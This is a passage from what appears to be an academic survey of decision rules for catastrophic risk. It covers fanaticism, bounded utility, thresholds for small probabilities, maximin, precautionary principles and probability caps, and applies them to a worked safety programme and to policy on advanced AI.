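Nordhaus found that the tails in two databases of past collapses in consumption were too thin for the theorem to apply. This is somewhat reassuring about depressions and wars, but less so about extinction, because economic history includes only disasters that left survivors.

### From statistics to the value of catastrophe

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the objections to the theorem and finds most of them less damaging than they look. One objection, which Nordhaus shares, is that the theorem values only a single small transfer to the future and doesn't determine how much to transfer. An infinite value for the first unit doesn't mean that people should give up everything. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility has 1 unit now and a 99% chance of having 1 unit later, with nothing otherwise. The marginal value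 of saving is infinite when nothing is saved, but the best plan is to save only about 7%.

Millner replies that this person can move consumption into the future with certainty, whereas a climate policy can only improve the odds. If warming has a fat tail under every policy, the infinite loss may return. With Nordhaus's own estimate of how fast damage rises with temperature, and a standard distribution for climate sensitivity, expected welfare is finite only if γ is below 1.5. The limit falls to 1.15 with Weitzman's steeper estimate.

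Physical limits on warming may not prevent an infinite expected loss either. In standard models, some consumption remains at any finite temperature, even one at which human blood would boil. But if consumption could reach zero, any positive probability of that would make the expected loss infinite when γ is 1 or more, even without a fat tail.

The successful objection is to the utility function. Millner replaces CRRA utility with a function that in effect adds a constant ν to consumption before applying the same kind of curve. This makes utility at zero consumption finite, so the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is also finite, even with a very fat tail. Raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowers that price by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further makes little difference. The axioms of expected utility give no reason to prefer any value of ν, so choosing one means deciding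 how bad it would be for consumption to reach zero.

This shifts the dispute from the shape of a tail to the value of a catastrophe, which the worked case sets at a loss of 120 units. The dispute is harder to settle when many people's utilities have to be combined. Millner proves that a society's total utility can fall without limit even when every member's utility has a lower bound, because a very small number of extremely cautious people can dominate the sum. The models also use the average consumption of whoever is alive, so a collapse of civilization counts only as poverty, the people who die are left out, and the average is undefined if humans go extinct.

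### The argument by small steps

The same problem arises with gains when payoffs can grow without limit. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, which looks like a good trade. The next ticket gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and each later one multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and dies that night.

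Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such prospects must have at least one of three features:

- It is timid: it sometimes permits turning down an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability.
- It is reckless: for any certain good and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough that the gamble is better.
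- It is non-transitive: it violates the transitivity axiom of expected utility theory.

The proof generalizes the devil's offers. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability. A finite number of slight falls leads from certainty to any probability above zero. By transitivity, a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is then better than the certain payoff at the start. This is recklessness, which most philosophers call fanaticism.

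Expected value is fanatical if value has no upper limit. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the listener gives it any fixed probability above zero, the stranger can name a payoff large enough to make paying worthwhile. Unlike Pascal's wager on the existence of God, the offer doesn't need an infinite reward.

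Fanaticism can also draw money away from preventing catastrophe. In the worked case, the programme costs 0.2 units and adds 0.6 in safety. Suppose people could instead spend the money on a one-in-a-trillion chance of making the future worth a quadrillion units. The expected gain would be 1,000 units, so by expected value they should drop the programme. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² would raise the payoff the gamble needs to about 10²⁴ units, but it would not remove the problem.

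### Putting a ceiling on utility

One way to avoid these problems is to put an upper and a lower limit on utility. As the devil's tickets approach the upper limit, another tenfold increase in years adds almost nothing, and the dying person can stop. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* points out that the usual axioms for expected utility already require such limits when they cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. A lower limit also removes the infinite loss in the dismal theorem.

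The main drawback of bounding utility is that choices can depend on things nobody can affect. Suppose the utility of N happy lives is N/(N + 1,000), which never reaches 1. One policy creates 100 happy lives for certain, and another has an even chance of creating 220 or none. If no other lives count, the certain policy is slightly better. If 10,000 happy lives were lived long ago on a distant planet, the gamble is better, because the utility curve is almost straight between 10,000 and 10,220 lives. An official would therefore have to estimate how many happy lives there had been elsewhere before choosing a policy.

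Kosonen proves that a bounded utility function applied to total well-being can also favor a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some. Suppose society counts well-being up to a total of 100 and almost nothing beyond that. A hundred people can each have 0.9 units for certain, or a single coin toss can decide whether they all get 2 or all get nothing. The coin toss gives each person a higher expected well-being, 1 instead of 0.9. But society's expected utility is only about 50 with the toss and 90 with the certain option, so society must choose the certain option even though it is worse for everyone.

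Any particular height for the ceiling is also hard to justify. A low ceiling makes these problems severe, while a very high one can still allow Pascal's mugging.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Other philosophers, including Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In the simplest version, a person assumes that very unlikely outcomes will not happen and then maximizes expected utility over the rest. This explains why people can ignore the mugger without doing any arithmetic.

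If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, lowering the chance of a good outcome from just above that level to just below it makes the outcome worthless, however good it is. The same happens at any other threshold, so the rule is timid. Kosonen adds that it violates independence, so people who follow it can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 prefers a 1 in 60,000 chance of a vast prize to $10. She will get her choice if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Before the toss, her chance of the prize is only 1 in 120,000, so she ignores it and will pay a small fee to switch to the $10. If the coin lands heads, the prize would again have a 1 in 60,000 chance, so she will pay another fee to switch back.

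The advice can also depend on how someone describes a risk. A 1% chance of catastrophe in a decade is about 1 in 360,000 per day, so a person who considers one day at a time would never act. Someone who divided the same 1% among 10,000 detailed stories of how the catastrophe could happen, each with a 1 in a million chance, could dismiss every story and conclude that there was no danger.

Dividing responsibility has the same effect. Suppose 1,000 funders share the programme in the worked case, and each one's payment lowers the risk by an equal amount:

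| | One government | Each of 1,000 funders |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.2 units | 0.0002 units |
| Reduction in the risk | 0.5 percentage points | 5 in a million |
| Expected benefit | 0.6 units | 0.0006 units |
| Benefit if chances below 1 in 100,000 count as zero | 0.6 units | 0 |

The benefit is three times the cost in both columns. But a funder who ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 counts the cost and none of the benefit. If every funder reasons this way, nobody pays, just as when governments fear making no difference. A single government with the same threshold would pay for the whole programme.

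### Unlikely catastrophes and small contributions

The funders dismiss the risk because one payment has only a five in a million chance of making the difference. They should consider the chance of the catastrophe itself, which is 1% and not negligible. An asteroid with a 1 in 10 billion chance of hitting the Earth is different, because the catastrophe remains extremely unlikely however many people help to prevent it.

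A better version of the rule applies the threshold to the outcomes instead of to the difference a person makes. Smith's method ranks the outcomes and cuts off a small probability at the best and worst ends. If each funder cuts off 1 in 100,000, the asteroid is removed entirely, but the chance of catastrophe is still 0.999% without her payment and 0.9985% with it. The difference remains five in a million, so she pays.

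Funders could also add their payments together and judge what the group achieves, which Kosonen discusses as collective difference-making. A thousand payments to the programme lower the risk by half a percentage point. Suppose 1,000 people instead pay for a machine that has a five in a million chance of working and would remove the whole risk. Together they lower the risk by 5 in 100 million, and more contributors would not lower it further. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities could refuse to fund the machine for that reason, but not the programme.

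This distinction matters for AI because the median estimate of existential risk among surveyed researchers was far from tiny. Someone who accepts that estimate cannot dismiss the danger as a Pascal's mugging just because one donor or laboratory changes it very little. They can still doubt that a particular safety project would work at any scale.

### Accepting the gamble

The last option is to accept fanaticism. Kosonen sets out an argument that makes this more attractive than the mugger does. Suppose a person can either create one happy life for certain or take a gamble with slightly more than a one-in-a-million chance of creating a million. A distant planet that she cannot affect has somewhere from 0 to 999,999 happy lives. All these numbers are nearly equally likely, but zero is very slightly more likely than the others, and the gamble pays off exactly when the number is zero.

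If she takes the certain option, the total across both planets could be anything from 1 to a million. The gamble gives the same probabilities for these totals, except that it moves a little probability from 1 to a million. It therefore stochastically dominates the certain option, much as in Tarsney's argument from background uncertainty. If the distant planet should not affect her choice, she should take the gamble even when that planet is empty. The same construction works for any probability above zero if the payoff is large enough.

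The two principles behind this argument conflict once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and creates 2ⁿ happy lives if that takes n tosses. Each possible number of tosses adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Stochastic dominance ranks this game above one that creates one life fewer in every case. But Kosonen shows that when the results of two games are tied to the same coins, a pair of the worse games can produce exactly the same totals as a pair of the better ones. So dominance and the full principle that distant events don't matter cannot both hold. Defenders of fanaticism can avoid this contradiction by restricting that principle to events that are independent of the choice, but the restricted principle seems less obvious.

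A fanatic may also end up paying to keep something she already has. Suppose she holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game with one extra life added to every outcome. Once she learns the result, it will be finite, while a new ticket to the ordinary game has infinite expected value. She will therefore pay $100 to exchange her ticket for a new one. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 now to stop herself from trading later, even though she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer.

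Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory also ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite good. A person who is unsure which theory is right may still be reckless. If she handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility across theories, even a small degree of belief in a reckless theory is enough to make her reckless.

For a risk like the one in the worked case, the choice between a ceiling, a threshold and fanaticism matters less than it might seem from these puzzles. A 1% risk is far above any sensible threshold, and the argument for halving it does not depend on an enormous payoff. The three views disagree mainly about very unlikely dangers and about rival projects with enormous promised payoffs.

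### Futures with no expected value

So far every finite gamble has had an expected value, even if that value was absurdly large. Some distributions have none. In the Pasadena game, a coin that first lands heads on toss n pays 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and costs the same amount if n is even. The expected value is then

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the terms in this order approaches 0.69. Taking two gains for every loss gives 1.04, and taking two losses for every gain gives 0.35. Other orders can produce any number. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so it has no expected value.

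Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined for someone who adds up the value of all future lives. Suppose humanity spreads into many isolated settlements, each of which can die out or found another, and is at least as likely to found one as to die. The settlements' combined lifespan then has a very fat tail. When the two chances are equal, a total a hundred times as large is only about ten times less likely to be exceeded, so larger and larger futures add more and more to the expected value. If life in the settlements could turn out to be good or miserable, the good futures add plus infinity to the expected value and the bad ones add minus infinity, which leaves the sum undefined.

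Giving the model any probability above zero, however small, leaves the whole forecast without an expected value, even if the rest of the forecast is ordinary. The objection that physics forbids endless growth works only if we are completely certain that it does. If the argument succeeds, we cannot use expected value to rank a 1% risk of extinction against a 0.5% risk, or even to show that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good choices.

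Several repairs help with the easier comparisons. One orders each option's outcomes from worst to best, matches them in that order, and averages the differences. It correctly rates the two cereals as equal and favors saving a child when the distant future would otherwise be the same. But it gives no answer when people can change the chance of extinction, because the differences then have no average.

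Wilkinson proposes cutting off the same small probability at both ends of each distribution, comparing the averages of what is left, and then letting the cut shrink toward zero. If good and bad futures are exactly balanced, this rule gives survival and extinction the same value. If good futures are even slightly more likely, the advantage of a lower extinction risk grows without limit as the cut shrinks, so people should accept any finite loss to lower the risk by one in a trillion. If bad futures are slightly more likely, the rule instead implies that people should accept any finite loss to raise the risk by that much.

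A utility function that flattens quickly enough for very good and very bad futures avoids this result and gives finite answers. Wilkinson is reluctant to accept that solution because it bases people's attitude to risk on what gives finite answers rather than on how much they care about risk. But the alternative makes every decision about extinction depend on whether happiness is slightly more likely than misery in the largest imaginable futures, which nobody can know.

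## Worst-case and precautionary rules

All the rules so far need probabilities, and people who face an unprecedented catastrophe may have none they trust. Worst-case rules compare the possible outcomes of each option, regardless of their likelihood. Precautionary rules concern how to act on a serious danger while the evidence is incomplete. Both are common in arguments about extinction, but they work poorly when people can reduce a risk without removing it.

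### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked case, the worst outcome without the programme is catastrophe, worth 0. The worst outcome with the programme is catastrophe after people have paid for it, worth −0.2, so maximin rules the programme out. It would also rule out a programme that cost one dollar and cut the risk from 99% to 1%, because catastrophe would still be possible. But if a programme eliminated the risk, maximin would favour it at any price below 120 units, or twelve times what people earn in the decade, even if the original risk was one in a trillion.

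Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice, across states, is smallest. Applying it to the worked case means separating the catastrophes that the programme would prevent from those it would not:

| | No catastrophe either way | Programme prevents catastrophe | Catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value without the programme | 120 | 0 | 0 |
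| Value with the programme | 119.8 | 119.8 | −0.2 |
| Regret without the programme | 0 | 119.8 | 0 |
| Regret with the programme | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The largest possible regret is 0.2 with the programme and 119.8 without it, so minimax regret funds the programme. However, the rule would fund almost anything that might work, including a programme that cost up to 60 units and had a one in a trillion chance of preventing catastrophe. It would also reject the original programme if there were any possibility, however remote, that the programme would cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen. Funding it would then have a possible regret of 120.2, which is more than 119.8.

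Maximin ignores reductions in the probability of a catastrophe, while minimax regret treats any chance of preventing one as equal to certain prevention. Under either rule, a good safety programme ranks the same as a bad one when some risk will remain.

Maximin and minimax regret give better advice when people apply them to an unknown probability instead of to the outcomes. Suppose the programme is known to halve the risk, but the initial risk, p, is unknown. The programme's expected net benefit is 60p − 0.2, which is positive when p is above 1 in 300, or about 0.33%. Maximin funds the programme if the highest credible value of p is above this threshold. Minimax regret funds it if the midpoint between the lowest and highest credible values is above the threshold. If p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.5%, maximin funds the programme and minimax regret narrowly rejects it.

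*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes the same midpoint rule for a doctor who must either monitor a patient or treat her aggressively, knowing only a range for the probability that she is ill. This is a sensible way to use worst-case rules, although someone still has to justify the ends of the range.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has spread through environmental agreements since the 1980s, in versions that differ widely. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Statement of 1998 calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents. Taleb and colleagues would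 forbid any action suspected of risking severe global harm unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel sets out the standard objection to the precautionary principle as a dilemma. The weak form is trivial, because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions. The strong form is incoherent, because precautions also carry risks, so the principle would forbid them too. In the worked case, the weak form rules out a lack of complete certainty as a reason to reject the programme, but it doesn't help people decide whether to spend 2% of income or 20%.

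### When maximin makes sense

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid both problems by limiting maximin to favorable cases. He imagines a choice between two options. One will bring either $100 or a bullet, and the other will bring either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should surely choose the second. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, traces Gardiner's conditions for using maximin to the philosopher John Rawls, who used them in a theory of justice:

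- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about any gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The alternatives could have outcomes that they can hardly accept.

Steel's summary of Gardiner includes the further condition that the precaution is certain to prevent catastrophe. In the worked case, the programme is cheap and the danger is unacceptable, but half the risk remains however much people pay. Maximin would reject the programme, but the advice to follow maximin doesn't apply here because the programme isn't certain to prevent catastrophe.

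Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, and Hopster observes that everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree on this. However, Sunstein notes that anyone who calls an outcome unrealistic is already judging its probability. Dangers can also be real before people can picture them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the example of viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine but later made biological warfare possible. This example is a reason not to demand a detailed story about how AI could cause a catastrophe, but it can't show that any particular story is credible.

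Critics often complain that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. If people can avoid a catastrophe for almost nothing, nearly every rule will recommend doing so. Steel adds that these easy cases give no guidance about what to do when the conditions fail. Gardiner thinks climate policy meets his conditions because the world economy can manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein disagrees, since much higher energy prices would mean more poverty and unemployment. *There is no core to precaution* uses examples from navigation to argue that no single decision rule could capture what careful people do.

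Sunstein defends maximin only in a restricted form. In *Maximin* (2020), he called it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general. In a later essay, he recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin favors the first. That is reasonable if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is important.

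Sunstein also describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, as well as other serious hazards with known ones. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for a very bad hazard with a 90% chance of occurring. He therefore thinks that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the others', the possible gains are similar, and the precaution doesn't involve extremely large losses. In harder cases he relies on judgment and leans toward protection against genuine catastrophe, even if that means taking too many precautions.

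Economists have objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes that people have probabilities to work with. Their choices may imply probabilities, but so do his dogs' choices, so this doesn't show that people know the odds. His defense is fair when people know nothing about the probabilities. Sunstein accepts that such cases are rare, and that the objection has some force when people can put limits on a probability.

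Maximin is often unnecessary when the uncertain benefits or risks have known limits. A regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting even if the benefits are at the low end. Similarly, if the risk in the worked case were between 1% and 5%, halving it would be worth between 0.6 and 3 units, which is more than the programme's cost of 0.2.

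### Does precaution forbid everything?

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argued that universal precaution would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all." This problem is serious for catastrophic risks. A new technology might cause a pandemic, but banning it might leave people without the means to stop one. A rule that excludes every option that might lead to catastrophe would therefore exclude both allowing the technology and banning it.

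Steel considers several replies and finds most of them inadequate. One is to ignore dangers for which the evidence falls below a threshold, but this doesn't help when the evidence that the precaution is itself dangerous also passes the threshold. Another is to consider only the danger that a precaution is meant to address. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery, for example, is being cautious about infection, not about resistant bacteria. But the doctor has no good reason to ignore resistance. A third reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. This doesn't help either, because a government that passes a regulation is also acting and may cause harm.

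Steel's answer is to require proportionality, which consists of two rules. Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. People can adjust how serious a harm must be, how much evidence they need and what action should follow, but they must apply the same standards to the danger and to the remedy. An appeal to precaution could not justify the US invasion of Iraq in 2003 if no version of the principle could consistently recommend it.

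Suppose the programme in the worked case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe itself. A precautionary rule against any chance of catastrophe would forbid the programme, but one that applies only to chances above 1 in 1,000 would support it. The consistency test therefore avoids paralysis whenever the danger is clearly more credible than the harm from the remedy. This seems to be the best general reply to Sunstein, though it reintroduces rough comparisons of probability.

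The efficiency rule is less helpful by itself. It would favor a token programme that costs almost nothing over one that halves the risk, unless the principle also sets a required level of safety. Some regulators set that level as a numerical limit on risk.

### Taleb's case for refusing any risk of ruin

Taleb and colleagues avoid paralysis by applying their precautionary principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the mistake doesn't kill everyone else. They would allow nuclear power on a small scale because an accident would stay local, but would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed beyond anyone's control. Sunstein thinks both technologies now look "badly out of date" as examples of where to use maximin, so it may be hard to identify a risk of ruin with confidence.

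The best-known argument for precautionary rules is that small risks of ruin, repeated often enough, add up to near-certain ruin. This is a good reason to distrust a government that calls each of its gambles exceptional. But it doesn't rule out taking a risk once, or a policy of taking at most ten risks of 1 in 10,000, for a total chance of ruin of at most about 0.1%.

One argument for precaution against a single risk is that extinction lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Any probability above zero then makes the expected harm infinite too, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. But this leaves no way to prefer a 0.5% chance of extinction to a 1% chance. The premise is also doubtful, because humanity might not have lasted forever anyway. If natural disasters had a 1 in 10 million chance of ending humanity each year, extinction now would take away ten million years on average, which is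 an enormous but finite loss.

Taleb and colleagues treat the natural risk as practically zero because life on Earth has survived trillions of variations over three billion years. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if everything on Earth had died, nobody would be alive to examine it.

The argument from repetition can favor taking a risk once. Suppose people face a 1% chance of extinction every decade, which gives them a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. A new technology has a 5% chance of killing everyone at the start, but if it doesn't, it lowers the risk to 0.1% a decade. With the technology, their chance of surviving a thousand years is 0.95 × 0.999^100, or 86%. A rule against taking any new risk of ruin would leave them with a 37% chance.

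Taleb and colleagues would distrust the numbers in this example. They think intervening to prevent one danger will almost certainly create others, and that stopping the activity that causes the danger is usually wiser. This advice is sensible when people can stop the activity, but it doesn't help against dangers that human activity doesn't cause, such as an asteroid.

A less famous part of their case, which applies fully to a single risk, is that doubts about a scientific model should make people more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. If an outcome has a normal distribution and ruin lies four standard deviations below the average, the chance of ruin is about 0.003%. If the true standard deviation is twice as large, ruin lies only two standard deviations below the average, and its chance is 2.3%, about 700 times higher.

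### Dangers that nobody has thought of

The model may also omit some dangers. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased when most surprises are unpleasant, because it includes only the dangers people have already thought of.

Their model is easier to follow with some numbers. A regulator is considering a project with a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of causing damage of 20, so she expects a net gain of 8. She doesn't know that there is a 20% chance that the project is of a more dangerous kind, whose damage would be 600. A study that costs 1 would reveal which kind it is. But she sees no reason to pay for the study, because it could not change her decision in any of the situations she has imagined. The results of three rules are:

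| Rule | What the regulator does | True expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected value over known dangers | Approves without a study | −3.6 |
| Strong precaution | Rejects without a study | 0 |
| Modified precaution | Pays for the study and approves only if it finds no greater danger | 5.4 |

The regulator can't calculate these results in advance because she doesn't know about the greater danger. She can only notice that similar decisions have led to bad surprises before. Grant and Quiggin's strong form excludes every plan that could turn out worse than a secure option, such as keeping things as they are. This excludes even the study, since she might pay for it and gain nothing. The modified form allows a plan that is open to bad surprises if it includes a fallback that limits the loss. Grant and Quiggin prove that, with a suitable fallback, the modified form does better than the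 strong form whenever a bad surprise is less than 50% likely.

Their model also supports putting the burden of proof on developers. Suppose a developer receives the benefit of 10 but other people bear the damage. If the regulator approves projects without a study, the developer has no reason to pay for one. If she rejects unstudied projects, the developer will pay for the study, because doing so brings an expected profit of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

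The argument depends on having a secure option. If keeping the status quo could also lead to a bad surprise, the strong form may rule out every option. The argument also assumes that surprises are mostly bad. Sunstein points out that new technologies may bring unexpected "miracles" too, so people need some evidence from similar cases before assuming the worst.

Dominitz and Manski restate the idea by adding a residual state, "none of the above", to the list of states the decision maker has thought of. They give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how fully it belongs on the list. These degrees are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. The decision maker doesn't know what would happen in the residual state, but she sets limits on how much better or worse one option could be than another in that state.

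In one version of minimax regret, the decision-maker multiplies the regret in each state by that state's degree of membership. Suppose a risky option is better than a safe one by at most 10 units in the states she has listed, all of which have full membership. In the residual state, the safe option is at least as good and could be up to 120 units better. She should then choose the safe option if the residual state's degree of membership is at least 10/120, or one twelfth.

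This makes the argument from unknown unknowns precise enough to criticize. The result depends on assuming that the safe option does no worse in situations nobody has imagined, which a critic of precaution would deny. It is also unclear how to establish that the degree of membership is a twelfth rather than a hundredth, and Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to choose a number.

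They don't recommend weighting maximin by probability in the same way. If every outcome has a positive value, multiplying the values in an impossible state by its probability of zero makes that state the worst case for every option, so maximin ranks all the options equally.

### Precaution about advanced AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the Rio Declaration and point out that many experts consider the danger serious despite disagreeing about its probability. They compare waiting for certainty about AI with waiting for certainty about climate change, which small island states opposed in 1991 by warning that "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

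The legal claim is open to dispute. An international maritime tribunal has linked precaution to states' general duty of care, but a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized the precautionary principle as general law. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a duty to act doesn't determine whether governments should require safety tests or ban the most advanced systems.

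The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much closer to strong precaution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) recounts that the statement calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly exceeds human abilities until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably. This puts the burden of proof on the developers. Grant and Quiggin's argument supports such a rule if the world without superintelligence is reasonably secure. Their modified form would also allow testing, but only if people could still shut a system down after discovering that it was dangerous, which rules out tests that could themselves lead to loss of control.

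The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a ban by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plans to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. If other countries continue, a national ban fails Gardiner's condition that the precaution must be sure to prevent catastrophe. Maximin would then rule out the ban for the same reason it rules out the programme in the worked case. The objection therefore defeats the appeal to maximin, but a ban that couldn't guarantee safety might still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk enough.

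*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban that would cover other countries too. It acknowledges that the agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule, but claims that the current path creates more. Permanent authoritarian rule could itself be an existential catastrophe, so a principle forbidding anything that might lead to one would also forbid the agreement. To pass Steel's consistency test, supporters need a standard of evidence that the danger from AI meets and the danger from the agreement does not. Their claim that the agreement is less risky than the current path is the right kind of argument, but it needs evidence about both dangers.

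The proposal also raises the question of how governments should respond if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%. Anyone who accepts that figure has little need for maximin. If survival is worth 120 units, a 10% risk is an expected loss of 12 units, which is more than people's total earnings in a decade. Someone who rejects the figure as a guess, as Sunstein might, is closer to the ignorance that Gardiner requires, but still has to show that people would lose little by giving up advanced AI. That is hard to believe of a permanent ban, given the possible gains in health and safety, but more plausible for a delay or a safer design that keeps most of the benefits.

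*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the precautionary principle to argue for building "Scientist AI", which would help people with research without pursuing goals of its own. If it worked nearly as well as AI agents, people would give up much less than under a ban. But it might not prevent a catastrophe, because others could still build agents. The proposal therefore also uses Scientist AI as a guardrail against those agents.

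A precautionary rule that applies only to sufficiently credible dangers can't guide people who are unable to tell whether a danger is credible enough. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) examines one such rule, that people should take low-cost measures to prevent suffering in any AI with a significant chance of being sentient. Researchers disagree about which signs of consciousness to look for, how much weight to give them and whether they apply to AI at all, so they may be unable to tell whether a system's chance of sentience is significant.

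## Caps on the probability of catastrophe

A probability cap rules out any option whose chance of catastrophe exceeds a set level, and leaves people free to pursue other goals with the options that remain. A government can use one to be cautious without forbidding everything, but it has to decide how much risk is too much. Aviation and nuclear regulators already use such limits, and in 2026 a group of AI forecasters proposed one for AI companies.

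### From Roy's rule to chance constraints

In 1952 Harry Markowitz and A. D. Roy separately explained why investors spread their money over many assets. *Comment* (2009) contrasts Markowitz's investor, who weighs the average return against its variability, with Roy's, who wants to survive. Roy's investor therefore chooses the portfolio with the smallest probability of disaster, defined as a return below some level d.

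Roy's investor may know only the mean return m and the standard deviation s of each portfolio. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the chance of a return of d or less is then at most s²/(m − d)² when m is above d. The investor minimizes this bound by picking the portfolio with the highest (m − d)/s. Suppose disaster means losing 10% or more, so d = −10%. A portfolio with a mean return of 8% and a standard deviation of 12% has a ratio of 1.5, and its chance of disaster is at most 44%. A portfolio with a mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 5% has a ratio of 3, and its chance of disaster is at most 11%. Roy's investor therefore picks the second portfolio, despite its lower mean return.

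In the worked case, Roy's rule funds the programme, but it would do so at any price because it depends only on the chance of disaster. In 1955 the economist Lester Telser proposed a less extreme version, which maximizes the expected return among the portfolios whose chance of disaster is no more than a chosen level α. Mathematicians call this kind of limit a chance constraint.

A chance constraint, which caps the probability of ruin, conflicts with expected utility. Markowitz proved that an investor who cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and who accepts the usual axioms, must subtract from expected wealth a fixed penalty for each percentage point of that probability. Under such a penalty, going from 0.74% to 0.76% is as bad as going from 0.01% to 0.03%. Under a cap of 0.75%, the first change is forbidden and the second makes no difference.

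Whether a cap allows a plan can also depend on when people apply it. In the earlier example, a coin toss decides whether the decade carries the usual 1% risk (heads) or no risk (tails). Before the toss, the chance of catastrophe without the programme is 0.5%, so a cap of 0.75% allows a plan that omits the programme. If the coin lands heads, that chance rises to 1%, and the same cap requires the programme.

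### Chichilnisky's axioms

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky derived a different kind of limit from axioms. She objects that expected utility is, in a technical sense, insensitive to rare events. If utilities are bounded and one option has a higher expected utility than another, there is a probability below which changing what happens in an event cannot reverse the ranking. In the worked case, if every outcome must be worth between −120 and 120 units, no event with a probability below 1 in 1,200 can overturn the programme's advantage of 0.4.

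Chichilnisky's axioms require sensitivity to both rare and frequent events. Rankings that satisfy them use a weighted sum of ordinary expected utility (weight λ) and a term that depends only on the rarest events (weight 1 − λ). Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) apply this criterion to global warming and to asteroids that could cause human extinction. They calculate that maximizing expected value would mean doing nothing to avoid extinction, which they find counterintuitive. They also show that following the criterion amounts to maximizing expected utility with a restriction on the worst outcome in a catastrophe.

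"Insensitive" is a harsh word for expected utility, which weights any chance of extinction by its probability, whether that is 1% or 1 in a million. How small a probability has to be before it stops affecting the choice depends on how close the two options are. The remedy also works badly when catastrophe is all or nothing. In the simplest version, the second term is the value of the worst outcome, which is 0 without the programme and −0.2 with it, so the criterion favours funding the programme only if λ is above one third. A floor of 0 on the worst outcome would forbid the programme, as maximin does. Restricting the worst outcome makes more sense when people can limit the damage, for example by building shelters that would let some survive an impact. When they can change only the probability of catastrophe, the limit has to apply to that probability.

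### Three caps on the worked case

| Cap on the chance of catastrophe | Without the programme (1%) | With the programme (0.5%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Allowed | Allowed | The cap is silent |
| 0.75% | Forbidden | Allowed | The programme is compulsory |
| 0.1% | Forbidden | Forbidden | Nothing passes |

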